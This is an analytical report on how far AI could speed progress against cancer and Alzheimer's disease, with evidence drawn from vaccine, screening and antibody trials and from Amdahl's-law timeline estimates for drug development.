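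No existing trend supports the other half of the forecast, a 95% fall in cases. US incidence has risen by 0.2% a year since 2012, and at that rate it would rise by 22% over a century. Some of the increase comes from finding more harmless tumours, so the underlying trend may be better than the measured one. Still, a 95% fall would require effective prevention for most cancers, and drugs that prevent disease in healthy people take the longest to test.

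### A vaccine made for each patient

The treatment closest to what Amodei described is intismeran autogene, a personalised vaccine from Moderna and Merck for people who already have cancer. After a surgeon removes a melanoma, technicians read the tumour's DNA and look for mutated proteins that the patient's healthy cells do not make. Software picks up to 34 of these targets, and Moderna makes a strand of mRNA with instructions for them. The patient's cells use the mRNA to make fragments of the mutated proteins, and the immune system learns to attack any remaining cancer cells that carry them.

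In August 2026 the companies announced that the vaccine had succeeded in phase 3, the first time a therapy of its kind had done so, according to Gioino (2026). OncLive's *Adjuvant Intismeran Autogene Plus Pembrolizumab Improves RFS and DMFS in Melanoma* (2026) gives the full results, which the researchers presented in October. They randomly assigned 1,137 patients at high risk of relapse to the vaccine or a placebo, in a ratio of two to one. Everyone also received pembrolizumab, a standard drug that releases a brake on immune cells. Half had been in the trial for more than 24.6 months.

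| Outcome | With the vaccine, at two years | With placebo, at two years | Hazard ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive with no recurrence | 82.2% | 70.0% | 0.58 (0.45–0.75) |
| Alive with no spread to distant organs | 88.5% | 80.2% | 0.62 (0.45–0.85) |
| Alive | Too early to say | Too early to say | 0.77 (0.45–1.31) |

For every eight patients who got the vaccine, about one more was free of cancer after two years. Serious side effects were only slightly more common, but 16.6% of vaccinated patients stopped at least one drug because of side effects, compared with 9.5% on placebo. The results do not yet show that the vaccine helps people live longer, because the range for survival includes no benefit. In an earlier, smaller trial, the vaccine group still had about half the risk of recurrence after five years, which is an encouraging sign that the effect lasts.

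AI deserves limited credit for this. Transformer reports that Moderna used ordinary machine learning in developing the vaccine, and calls it a huge stretch to describe the vaccine as an AI discovery, as many people in Silicon Valley did. The dates support that judgement, because patients with five years of follow-up by mid-2026 must have joined the earlier trial by about 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Neither trial compared the software's choice of targets with targets chosen another way, so nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from choosing them well.

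Even so, the vaccine is better evidence for Amodei's argument than its history suggests. Designing a separate drug by hand for every patient would take experts far too much work, and he predicted that automation would make such treatments practical. Manufacturing succeeded for more than 99% of the patients in the vaccine group. Faster production might help further. The typical patient waited 64 days for the first dose, and the two groups relapsed at the same rate during the first six months. After that, the vaccine group's rate was 58% lower. Georgina Long, who led the study, attributes the lack of early benefit to the wait for the vaccine and the time the immune system needs to respond.

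Aiming at many targets should also make it harder for a tumour to become resistant, just as two drugs are harder to escape than one. But a tumour cell can escape all 34 targets if it stops displaying protein fragments on its surface, because immune cells then have nothing to recognise.

### An AI hypothesis tested on tumour cells

In October 2025, Google and Yale University described C2S-Scale, an AI system that had found a possible way to make tumour cells display more of these fragments. It is a language model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Its developers represent each cell as a "sentence" that lists the cell's genes from most to least active. They trained the model on tens of millions of these sentences, along with ordinary text, so that it could predict how a drug would change a cell's list.

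The researchers wanted a drug that would help only where the immune system had already begun to respond. Such a response releases interferon, which makes cells display more protein fragments, but often there is too little interferon to expose the tumour. They had the model simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs on tumour samples from patients, where immune signals were present, and on isolated cancer cells without those signals. The model predicted that silmitasertib, an experimental drug that blocks the enzyme CK2, would have a strong effect in the tumour samples and little effect in the isolated cells.

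The team then tested the drug on human cells of a type that was not in the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone did not change the display of fragments, and a low dose of interferon had a small effect. Together they increased the display by about 50%. Scientists already knew that CK2 influences the immune system, but apparently nobody had reported this effect of the drug.

The model made a prediction that an experiment confirmed, which most models of cells have not done. But this is one success, and a laboratory cannot tell how much time the model would save without knowing how many of its other suggestions would fail. Google said that earlier research had already shown such an effect for between 10% and 30% of the drugs the model picked out. That is reassuring about the method, but the other drugs remain unproven. A screen like this can be useful even if most of its suggestions are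 wrong, as long as they are cheap to test.

The experiment did not show that immune cells killed more of the tumour cells afterwards, and it involved no patients. Doctors had already given silmitasertib to people in trials for other purposes and learned something about its safety. A team testing the combination could therefore skip much of the preclinical work, but it would still have to run the trials.

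### AI in breast screening

AI can also reduce cancer deaths without any new drug, by helping doctors find tumours while they are easier to treat. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this method or one that used AI, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026).

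In the study described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this method cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers than the standard method. The rate of false alarms did not go up.

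Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. To check this, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, which many headlines called a 12% reduction. These counts are small enough to be compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to a fifth more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI with fewer readings is no worse than two radiologists, and it did. The reported falls of 27% in aggressive interval cancers and 21% in large ones come from even smaller numbers.

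MASAI did not measure deaths, which would take many more years. Breast cancer will kill about 42,000 American women in 2026. If AI screening prevented a tenth of these deaths, that would be roughly 4,200 a year, or 0.7% of all American cancer deaths. Even that may be optimistic, since screening accounts for only a quarter of the progress against breast cancer since 1989, and treatment for the rest, according to one study that Siegel and colleagues cite. AI would also save less work in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads a mammogram.

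Lung cancer kills three times as many Americans as breast cancer, and the main problem is that too few people get scanned, not a shortage of good scan readers. Scanning people at high risk reduces their chance of dying from lung cancer by 16% to 24%, but in 2022 only 18% of those who qualified had been scanned in the past year. Wider use of this existing test could save thousands of lives, and a more intelligent model would help mainly by making it easier to find and invite people who qualify.

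### Javorsky's case that intelligence is not the shortage

Unused tests of this kind fit the argument of *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026). Javorsky disputes the claim that a superintelligence will cure cancer and that the world should therefore hurry to build one. She is enthusiastic about AI tools that scientists build for a particular purpose from carefully collected data, such as programs that read mammograms, predict whether a drug is toxic or show a surgeon where a tumour ends. More than a decade after her father died of cancer, she went back to the medical literature and found that survival for his disease had hardly changed.

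She argues that scientific knowledge has already grown rapidly without a matching rise in treatments. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days. There are more trained scientists than laboratories can equip, and she says the number of new therapies is flat. If she is right, adding millions of virtual biologists would lengthen the wait for laboratory space.

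Her evidence on this point is weaker than her conclusion. An estimate of how fast knowledge doubles mostly reflects how much people publish, but Amodei's argument is about a small number of exceptional discoveries, so the number of ordinary papers neither supports nor refutes it. The FDA now approves about twice as many new drugs a year as it did in the 2000s, so drug output is not really flat either. Her father's cancer is also not typical. Five-year survival for people whose cancer had already spread to distant organs rose from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35% in 2015–2021. However, there is a shortage of laboratory capacity.

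Javorsky's point about incentives is harder to answer. Companies sometimes abandon promising drugs for reasons unrelated to biology. Her example is tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was difficult to make and close to losing its patent, so further trials would not have been profitable. Even if an AI had shown that the drug was worth testing, the company might still have stopped. The best reply is that AI could make some drugs more profitable to develop. If a very small team can develop a drug, as Mithril Medicine's founder tried to do for muscular dystrophy, drugs with small markets become more attractive. That helps with the early work, but large trials cost far more, and AI has done much less to make them cheaper.

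Javorsky describes American health care as a coordination failure, in which everyone can see the system getting worse but no one can fix it alone. She thinks a crisis could also be an opportunity, because 83% of Americans want substantial change and AI could remove a lot of friction. Amodei also wants reform, but he expects very capable AI to help people get around bad institutions, while Javorsky wants them repaired first so that better science can reach patients.

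She also objects to the cost. On the podcast she put spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at more than $540 billion, 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main public funder of American cancer research. The comparison does not show that AI is taking money from cancer research, because most of the investors who pay for data centres would not otherwise have funded cancer biology. Her worry is more convincing for venture capital, where funding for new biotechnology ideas is at a ten-year low and AI companies compete for the same money.

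The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of today's language models, agrees with most of this but thinks she undervalues better algorithms. In *F Cancer*, he argues that AI will have to reason far better about chemistry and biology before it can beat cancer. He cites David Ricks's remark that general models are bad at such questions, but that remark now looks outdated. Marcus also suspects that many failed drugs do work for some patients, but nobody knows how to identify those patients. This point is stronger, and it helps the optimists more than he may have intended.

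If a drug helps one patient in five, its average effect in a trial is a fifth as large as if it helped everyone, and by the usual rule for trial size, the company would need about 25 times as many patients to detect it. An AI that could identify in advance the patients who would benefit might rescue some of these drugs. It could start with data from finished trials, so this gain would come from intelligence alone. How often it would succeed depends on whether those trials recorded the feature that distinguishes the patients who benefit.

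### Scientists' objections in August 2026

Amodei's post about curing cancer drew more technical objections. Transformer pointed out that cancer researchers have no archive like the one AlphaFold learned from, and that a cure might be anything from a tablet to a living cell. Hospitals and companies hold huge amounts of old data, but the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe doubted that anyone knows how to clean it up or whether that is possible. Scientists wrote much of it down for their own use, in notebooks or on disks, and left out details that a model would need.

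Some biotechnology investors accept this and have changed what they invest in. Jory Bell, who leads AI-driven biology investments at the firm Playground Global, said he now favours companies that have found their own way to produce data where none exists. This approach helps with measurements that a laboratory can repeat thousands of times, but not with data on how long patients survive. Eric Kelsic, the chief executive of the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, took a middle position, saying that AI will not cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people do.

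Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, objected to the hurry. She carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer, but wrote that she would still wait longer for a cure if that let people approach the new technology more carefully. Waiting would do great harm, since cancer kills more than 188,000 people worldwide every week. But her position would make sense even if Amodei were right that AI will speed up cancer research.

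Perhaps the most common objection is that there are many different cancers, and the personalised vaccine is the best reply. Moderna can use the same process to design a vaccine from any tumour's DNA, so it does not need a new invention for each mutation. Merck and Moderna are already running phase 2 and 3 trials in bladder, lung and kidney cancer as well as melanoma. If several of these succeed, one method will have helped against diseases that have little in common. It may not work equally well in all of them, since tumours differ in how many mutations a vaccine can target and how well they keep immune cells out. The companies still have to test the method in each cancer separately, and each trial takes time because they must wait to see which patients' tumours return.

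## What the prediction means for Alzheimer's disease

Doctors almost never take samples from the brain of a living person with Alzheimer's disease, whereas a surgeon can remove a tumour and a laboratory can read its DNA. Partly for that reason, researchers know less about the cause of Alzheimer's than about the causes of most cancers. AI could speed up the search for a cause, but the disease develops over decades, and to show that a drug prevents it, researchers have to give the drug to people who are still well and wait to see who declines.

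### Plaques, tangles and an unsettled cause

Alzheimer's is the most common cause of dementia and affects about 7 million people in the United States. It usually starts with mild cognitive impairment, when people have trouble with memory or thinking but can still manage everyday life. Over several years it becomes dementia, and they lose their independence.

In Alzheimer's disease, two proteins build up in the brain. Amyloid-beta, a fragment of a larger protein, clumps into plaques between nerve cells. Tau, which normally supports the internal structure of a nerve cell, comes loose and forms tangles inside the cell. Amyloid begins to build up 10 to 20 years before the first symptoms. By the time someone sees a doctor about their memory, many nerve cells have already died.

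For decades, most drug companies followed the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that amyloid sets off the rest of the damage. The best evidence for it comes from families who inherit mutations that make them produce too much amyloid and who get Alzheimer's unusually young. *Artificial Intelligence for Natural Products Drug Discovery in Neurodegenerative Therapies* notes that these families account for less than 5% of cases. It also gives evidence that amyloid is not the whole explanation. Many older people with normal memories have a lot of it, and tau tangles match the symptoms more closely. Amyloid may start the disease while tau, inflammation or something else keeps it going. If so, removing amyloid would help most before symptoms appear.

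Results in mice have often misled Alzheimer's researchers. Mice don't naturally get the disease, so scientists give them human genes with rare inherited mutations that cause it, often several at once, and plaques form within months. A drug that works in these mice has treated an artificial, very fast version of the disease. Miziak, Pluta and Czuczwar (2026), in *Current Possible Newer Pharmacological Treatment Options for Alzheimer's Disease*, conclude that trials in people have generally not confirmed promising laboratory results. *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* puts the failure rate of Alzheimer's drugs between 2002 and 2012 at 99.6%. The failure rate for drugs of all kinds was about 92% in the following decade.

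### Amodei's reason for optimism

In his 2024 essay, Amodei accepted that the cause of Alzheimer's had been very hard to find, but he thought better measurement tools could reveal it by isolating one biological effect from the others. He saw a good chance that once scientists understood the cause, "relatively simple interventions" could eventually prevent the disease.

The history of amyloid both supports and weakens this argument. Scientists first imaged amyloid in living people's brains in the early 2000s, and the scans showed how early the build-up begins, which nobody could have learned from symptoms. But more than 20 years later, experts still disagree about how much amyloid matters. Scans can show that amyloid and dementia often occur together, but not what would happen to a patient without the amyloid. Amodei asked for tools that isolate effects, which scans don't do. Biologists can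 isolate effects in cells and animals by changing one thing at a time, but in the human brain, usually only a drug can make that change. The final proof of a cause will therefore probably come from a clinical trial.

Amodei may still be right that the intervention will be simple, but a simple tablet would take as long to test as a complicated antibody if doctors had to wait for the same outcome in both trials.

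### Lecanemab and donanemab

The FDA has approved two antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. In their main trials, doctors scored memory and everyday functioning on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher is worse.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | About 17.5 months |
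| Average worsening with the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Average worsening with placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Slowing of decline | 27% | 29% |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

If decline is steady, a 27% slowing over 18 months means that patients on lecanemab reach the same point about five months later than they would without it. Donanemab worked better in people whose tau had spread less, which fits the idea that early treatment is better. Its maker, Eli Lilly, reports a 36% slowing on this scale among the 1,182 participants with low or medium tau.

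Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but the donanemab investigators attributed three deaths in the drug group and one in the placebo group to treatment. Patients need repeated brain scans to check for swelling. A newer schedule reduces the risk by raising the dose of donanemab more gradually, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

Whether patients and families would notice the benefit is disputed. In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined the results of 17 trials, which tested seven amyloid antibodies and had 20,342 participants in total. Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* describes the drugs' effects on decline as absent or trivial. Cochrane also reports that 119 of every 1,000 people given the antibodies had brain swelling, compared with 12 of every 1,000 given placebo.

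Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that the average was meaningless. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) explains that only two of the 17 trials tested lecanemab or donanemab. Twelve others tested drugs that had failed, and three tested aducanumab, which its maker has withdrawn. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, replied that even the successful trials found benefits of only about 2% of the tests' range.

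Both sides have a point. A rough calculation shows that the failed drugs did pull the average down, but that the approved ones are still weak. Statisticians compare effects by dividing the average benefit by the standard deviation, and they usually call a result of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Cochrane's combined result for the 18-point scale was 0.12. With a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which the planners of another large Alzheimer's trial assumed, the result is about 0.17 for lecanemab and about 0.27 for donanemab.

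A small benefit could grow if treatment keeps slowing the disease. Over the three years of the donanemab trial and its extension, the gap between treated patients and an untreated group kept widening. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Extended Phase III Trial of Alzheimer's Drug Showed Growing Benefit* notes that the untreated people came from a separate study, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. Within the trial, people who started donanemab earlier were less likely to progress to the next stage of the disease than those who started later.

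### The semaglutide trials

Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, failed as an Alzheimer's treatment in two phase 3 trials, despite encouraging evidence from animals. Novo Nordisk tested the drug in tablet form because medical records suggested that people with diabetes or obesity who took drugs of this type got dementia less often. An AI looking through the same records would probably have recommended semaglutide too.

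*Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg flexible dose* (2026), published in The Lancet, reports on two trials for which the company screened 9,981 people in 40 countries to find 3,808 participants with early Alzheimer's. After two years, patients on semaglutide had declined as much as those on placebo. The company had designed the trials to detect a 20% slowing of decline. The results rule out a slowing of more than about 15% in one trial and 8% in the other, so the trials are unlikely to have missed a useful benefit. The company announced the results in November 2025, four and a half years after the first participant joined.

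These trials tested treatment after symptoms had begun, while the records mostly covered people who did not yet have dementia. Semaglutide might still help prevent Alzheimer's in people with diabetes, but finding out would require an even longer trial.

### More drugs and a promising attack on tau

The number of Alzheimer's drugs in trials is growing quickly. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) counts 158 drugs in 192 trials on 1 January 2026, up from 138 drugs in 182 trials a year earlier. Of the 158 drugs, 36 were in phase 3. Ten years ago, a third of the drugs in trials targeted amyloid, 6% targeted tau and 6% targeted inflammation. Now about a fifth target each of the three. The field depends less on one theory as a result, which should improve the odds that at least one drug works.

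Biogen's diranersen had the most encouraging recent result. It is a short synthetic strand of genetic material that makes cells produce less tau, and doctors inject it into the spinal fluid twice a year. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that after 96 weeks in a phase 2 trial, people on the 60 mg dose had declined 38% less than those first assigned to placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on the 18-point scale, equivalent to a delay of about eight months. That is a larger effect than lecanemab or donanemab had in their main trials, though those trials were shorter.

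The 60 mg dose gave the best results of the doses tested, and picking the best of several doses tends to exaggerate a drug's effect. The figures are also interim. If a phase 3 trial confirmed them, they would be strong evidence that tau helps drive the disease. However, patients taking diranersen still got worse.

### What AI has contributed so far

Most AI work on Alzheimer's drugs has looked for new uses for existing drugs. In July 2025, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, and the Gladstone Institutes proposed combining two cancer drugs, letrozole and irinotecan, to treat Alzheimer's. *Do These Two Cancer Drugs Have What It Takes to Beat Alzheimer's?* (Gadye, 2025) describes how they chose the drugs.

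The team first used data from the brains of people who had died with or without Alzheimer's to identify genes that were unusually active or inactive in each type of cell. They then searched a database of how 1,300 drugs affect gene activity for drugs that cause the opposite changes. Of these, 25 reversed the pattern in several cell types, and 10 of those already had FDA approval. Next, they checked the records of 1.4 million patients over 65 and found five drugs whose users seemed to get Alzheimer's less often. They then gave letrozole and irinotecan to mice with an aggressive form of the disease. The combination reduced tau clumps and restored the animals' memory, while either drug alone did little to the clumps.

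The method is a sensible way to narrow a long list of drugs, though much of it is conventional statistics rather than AI. The patient records are the weakest part of the evidence. According to Lifespan Research Institute, patients on letrozole had about a 53% lower risk of Alzheimer's than usual, and those on irinotecan about an 80% lower risk. But people with cancer already tend to have less Alzheimer's, according to The Medicine Maker's *Rewiring the Brain*. Some die before they could develop it, and irinotecan is often given for advanced cancer. *Disentangling the inverse relationship between cancer and Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease* cites a large study in which hormone treatment for breast cancer, which includes letrozole, was associated with only a 7% lower risk.

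Irinotecan can also cause severe diarrhoea and dangerously low white blood cell counts, so it would hardly be suitable for healthy people to take for years. The team hoped to start a trial in Alzheimer's patients. Yadong Huang, one of the senior scientists, told the journalist Aria Bendix that an existing drug usually takes two or three years to reach that stage.

In *Single-Microglia Transcriptomic Transition Network-based Prediction*, Xu, Danziger and colleagues (2025) used a similar combination of gene activity and patient records to pick ketorolac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Years earlier, records had suggested that people who took such painkillers were less likely to develop Alzheimer's, but a trial of two others, naproxen and celecoxib, found no protection. *Preliminary In Vitro and In Vivo Insights* reports that tetrabenazine, a top-ranked drug on a computer-generated list of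 candidates, did not improve memory in mice. Two other drugs from that list blocked the enzyme BACE1 in the laboratory, but several large companies have already given up on BACE1 as an Alzheimer's target, according to *Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer's disease*.

AI has also helped find a possible new target. In 2025, biologists at the University of California, San Diego, used AI to predict the shape of PHGDH, a protein whose level rises with the disease. One part resembled the DNA-binding part of other proteins, a similarity that was not apparent from its amino acid sequence. The team found that PHGDH can switch genes on and so disturb brain cells, and a compound that blocks this effect improved memory in mice. Better measurement and prediction revealed a mechanism that people had missed, much as Amodei expected. Nobody yet knows whether the mechanism matters in patients.

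AI has already reached patients in diagnosis. Since 2024, radiologists in the United States have been able to use FDA-cleared software to help find the brain swelling that amyloid antibodies can cause. The software makes existing treatment safer but not more effective.

### Waiting for healthy people to decline

No drug is approved for people who have amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. Several companies are trying to show that treatment at this stage works, and their trials give a realistic idea of how long that takes.

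| Drug | Trial began | Time in the trial for each person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solanezumab | 2014 | About 4.6 years | No benefit, announced in 2023 |
| Lecanemab | 2020 | About 4 years | Last participants due to finish around the end of 2028 |
| Donanemab | August 2021 | Up to 6.4 years | Due by November 2027 |
| Trontinemab | 2026 | Not yet known | Recruiting |

Solanezumab attached to loose amyloid but did not clear plaques, so we can infer little about the newer drugs from its failure. Trontinemab is an antibody with an added part that helps it get from the blood into the brain. Good News For The UK's *NHS trial tests Alzheimer's drug on healthy adults to prevent symptoms* (2026) reports that the trial is recruiting people aged 55 to 80 with biomarkers of Alzheimer's.

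The donanemab trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, has no fixed end date. In a March interview with BrightFocus (2026), the neurologist Jeffrey Cummings said the results will come once a certain number of participants have developed mild cognitive impairment, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* lists 2,996 participants. About 800 of them are in a later addition that tests the safety of a different dosing schedule, which leaves about 2,200 for the main question. The drug's maker ran part of the trial remotely to make it easier to join, but the timing of the results still depends on how quickly participants decline.

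The table shows how long a new preventive drug would take if AI found the true cause of Alzheimer's at the start of 2027. The usual pace comes from industry averages. The faster pace assumes that AI shortens the design stage about as much as the best drug companies report, that the early trials go quickly, and that the prevention trial takes as long as donanemab's.

| Step | Usual pace | Faster, waiting for symptoms | Faster, with a blood test accepted |
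|---|---|---|---|
| Design and preclinical work | 5.5 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Prevention trial | 6.25 years | 6.25 years | 2.5 years |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 0.75 years | 0.75 years |
| Approval | End of 2045 | Start of 2039 | Spring 2035 |

AI and faster trials would save about seven years, but the drug would still miss the November 2036 deadline by more than two years. If a drug that doctors already prescribe for something else went straight into phase 2 in 2027, even a full-length prevention trial could lead to approval around the start of 2036. The search for new uses of old drugs is therefore more important to meeting Amodei's deadline than its record so far suggests.

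A very effective drug might also shorten the wait. The formula for the number of deaths a cancer trial needs works for cases of cognitive decline too. If a drug halved the risk of decline, a trial would need about 65 cases to show it. With 2,200 participants, half of them on placebo, and 5% of untreated people declining each year, that many cases would occur in about 10 months once everyone had joined.

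But this assumes that the drug protects people from the first day. People who decline in the first year or two probably had extensive damage before they joined the trial. If the drug had no effect for two years and then halved the risk, the same trial would need about four and a half years of follow-up. The time a drug takes to start helping could therefore matter more than how quickly AI designed it.

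### What the p-tau217 blood test could save

When amyloid builds up in the brain, the level of p-tau217, a form of the protein tau, rises in the blood. Laboratories can measure it in an ordinary blood sample, so many people no longer need an expensive scan or a spinal tap to find out whether they have amyloid. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) reports that doctors can already use a test from Roche and Lilly for patients with memory problems. The test uses ordinary laboratory chemistry and does not need AI.

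In prevention trials, p-tau217 is safest to use for recruitment. Researchers can test thousands of healthy volunteers and invite only those with raised levels. NEWDIGS's *Drug Development Pipeline in Alzheimer's Disease* says that 57% of current Alzheimer's trials use biomarkers to select participants and 27% use them as a main outcome.

The last column of the timeline table assumes that regulators take a bolder step and accept a fall in p-tau217 as a surrogate endpoint, in place of slower decline. A company could then recruit for a year, treat each participant for 18 months and compare blood samples, which would save almost four years. The FDA accepted a similar surrogate in 2021, when it gave aducanumab accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid. That decision was controversial, and Biogen later withdrew the drug.

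To justify the step, researchers would have to show that drugs which lower p-tau217 also keep people well, and that a larger fall brings a larger benefit. In the semaglutide trials, the drug lowered p-tau217 and several other markers by up to 10% in the spinal fluid of a smaller group who gave samples, but patients did no better. P-tau217 in the blood did not change, so the blood test correctly indicated that the drug was not working. But one failed drug cannot show whether the test would also identify a drug that works.

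How a drug works also affects what a change in p-tau217 means. Diranersen makes cells produce less tau, so p-tau217 could fall because there is less tau overall, even if the brain is no healthier. A drug that reduces inflammation might protect memory without changing p-tau217. Regulators might therefore have to decide separately for each type of drug whether p-tau217 is a good measure of benefit.

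The timing is more favourable. The donanemab and lecanemab prevention trials should produce results by about 2029, and researchers can compare the p-tau217 levels in participants' blood with their later health. A drug for a target found in 2027 would not need those findings until its own prevention trial began in about 2032. If both antibodies lowered p-tau217 and prevented symptoms, there would be a strong case for using the blood test with other amyloid drugs. If they lowered it but people declined anyway, regulators would have good reason to reject that use.

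### A known cause, a promising drug or proven prevention

By 2036, someone could announce an Alzheimer's breakthrough that falls well short of what Amodei promised investors. The result AI could bring soonest is a known cause, because much of the work is connecting existing data and choosing experiments. But scientists have announced likely causes before, so a new claim would be convincing only after a drug that acts on the cause had changed the course of the disease in people.

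A *promising drug* is very likely by 2036, and diranersen arguably counts as one already. With 158 drugs in trials, several more should produce good phase 2 results within a decade, with or without AI. Most of the past century's promising Alzheimer's drugs later failed, so a good phase 2 result would be weak evidence of when the disease will end.

*Proven prevention* by 2036 is possible, but would most likely come from donanemab, lecanemab or trontinemab, which are already in trials. Companies developed all three before today's AI models existed. These drugs have a small effect after symptoms begin, so even a successful trial might show that they delay the disease for some people rather than prevent it for most. A new drug aimed at a cause that AI discovers in 2027 could be approved by 2036 if regulators accepted the blood test, but proof that it keeps people well would probably come a few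 years later.

None of these results would restore the memories of people who already have dementia. *Repurposed drug prioritization pipeline for a multi-arm platform trial* cites a forecast that 152.8 million people worldwide will have some form of dementia by 2050. Effective prevention in 2036 could make that number much smaller. But many people who already had Alzheimer's would live with it into the 2040s unless researchers also found a way to repair the brain, which Amodei thought might be very difficult.

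## How much faster the whole path could become

An Alzheimer's prevention drug would reach patients more than a decade after AI had found its target, mainly because nobody could hurry the last trial. Computer engineers ran into the same problem in the 1960s. New machines could run part of a program much faster, and they wanted to know how much sooner the whole program would finish. The answer, Amdahl's law, works for any process whose steps follow one another:

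overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that an improvement affects, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes.

### Early work at ten times the speed

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4.5 years of work before human trials and 7.5 years of trials and regulatory review. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, gives 10 to 12 years as the usual length, so 12 is slow but ordinary. If AI makes the work before trials ten times as fast, *p* is 4.5 / 12 = 0.375 and *s* is 10, and the whole path becomes only 1.5 times as fast.

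| What changes | Before trials | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up | Latest start for approval by August 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 years | 7.5 years | 12 years | 1 | August 2024 |
| Early work 2.5 times as fast | 1.8 years | 7.5 years | 9.3 years | 1.3 | April 2027 |
| Early work 10 times as fast | 0.45 years | 7.5 years | 7.95 years | 1.5 | September 2028 |
| Early work takes no time | 0 | 7.5 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 | February 2029 |
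| Early work 10 times as fast, trials and review twice as fast | 0.45 years | 3.75 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 | June 2032 |
| Everything 10 times as fast | 0.45 years | 0.75 years | 1.2 years | 10 | June 2035 |

August 2036 is ten years after Amodei's post. To have a drug by then, a company would have to start within months if the early work became 2.5 times as fast, which is about the gain Insilico Medicine reports for its own projects. If the early work became ten times as fast, the company could wait until about September 2028, but a drug based on any cause of disease that AI discovered after that would come too late.

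Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has argued that AI could cut a decade of drug discovery to a few weeks, according to Shrivastav. If he is right about all the work before human trials, patients would get the drug in this example only about five months sooner than with a tenfold speedup. Most of the further time AI could save on a single drug therefore has to come from the trials.

Halving the time drugs spend in trials is ambitious but plausible, because a few drugs have already done better. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, went from its first patient in 1998 to American approval in May 2001. Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, took two years and eight months, from March 2013 to November 2015. Both worked so well in a genetically defined group of patients that the FDA accepted early signs of benefit without waiting for survival data. If AI produced many drugs like these, a path of three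 to four years would be realistic for some cancers, but not for a drug that prevents dementia.

ProMarket similarly argues that AI has lowered the cost of the cheap part of development but left the cost of the expensive part "exactly where it was". That slightly overstates the case, since AI found eligible patients faster in the Boston heart-failure trial, though it saved only months.

### Whether better design can replace testing

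Amdahl's law assumes that doing the early work better leaves the later work unchanged. Amodei disputes exactly this, because he expects better-designed drugs to need shorter trials. Economists have a more flexible formula. In a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used it to study an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. For drug development, it becomes:

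overall speed-up = (*p* × *s*^*r* + 1 − *p*)^(1/*r*)

The new number, *r*, describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When *r* is −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. As *r* rises towards 0, replacement gets easier, and the speed-up approaches *s*^*p*. The table uses the same drug as before.

| Early work becomes | Hard to replace trials (*r* = −1) | Somewhat easier (*r* = −0.5) | Much easier (*r* close to 0) |
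|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.5 | 13 |

This helps to explain why people disagree so much about superintelligence and medicine. Those who have the left-hand column in mind expect a superintelligent AI to do little more than a very good one, while those who have the right-hand column in mind expect it to change everything. The right-hand column cannot be correct for a disease in which doctors must wait a year or more for the outcome, because the total time can never fall below that wait. Whenever some delay is unavoidable, *r* has to be below zero and the speed-up has a ceiling. Better drugs and better endpoints raise that ceiling, whereas faster design alone only brings development closer to it.

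### More drugs without faster drugs

Drugs per year follow a different formula from time per drug. Over the long run:

approvals per year = candidates entering trials per year × share approved

The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, and about 7.9% of candidates succeed, which implies that roughly 630 enter trials each year. This simplified calculation shows how the two gains multiply.

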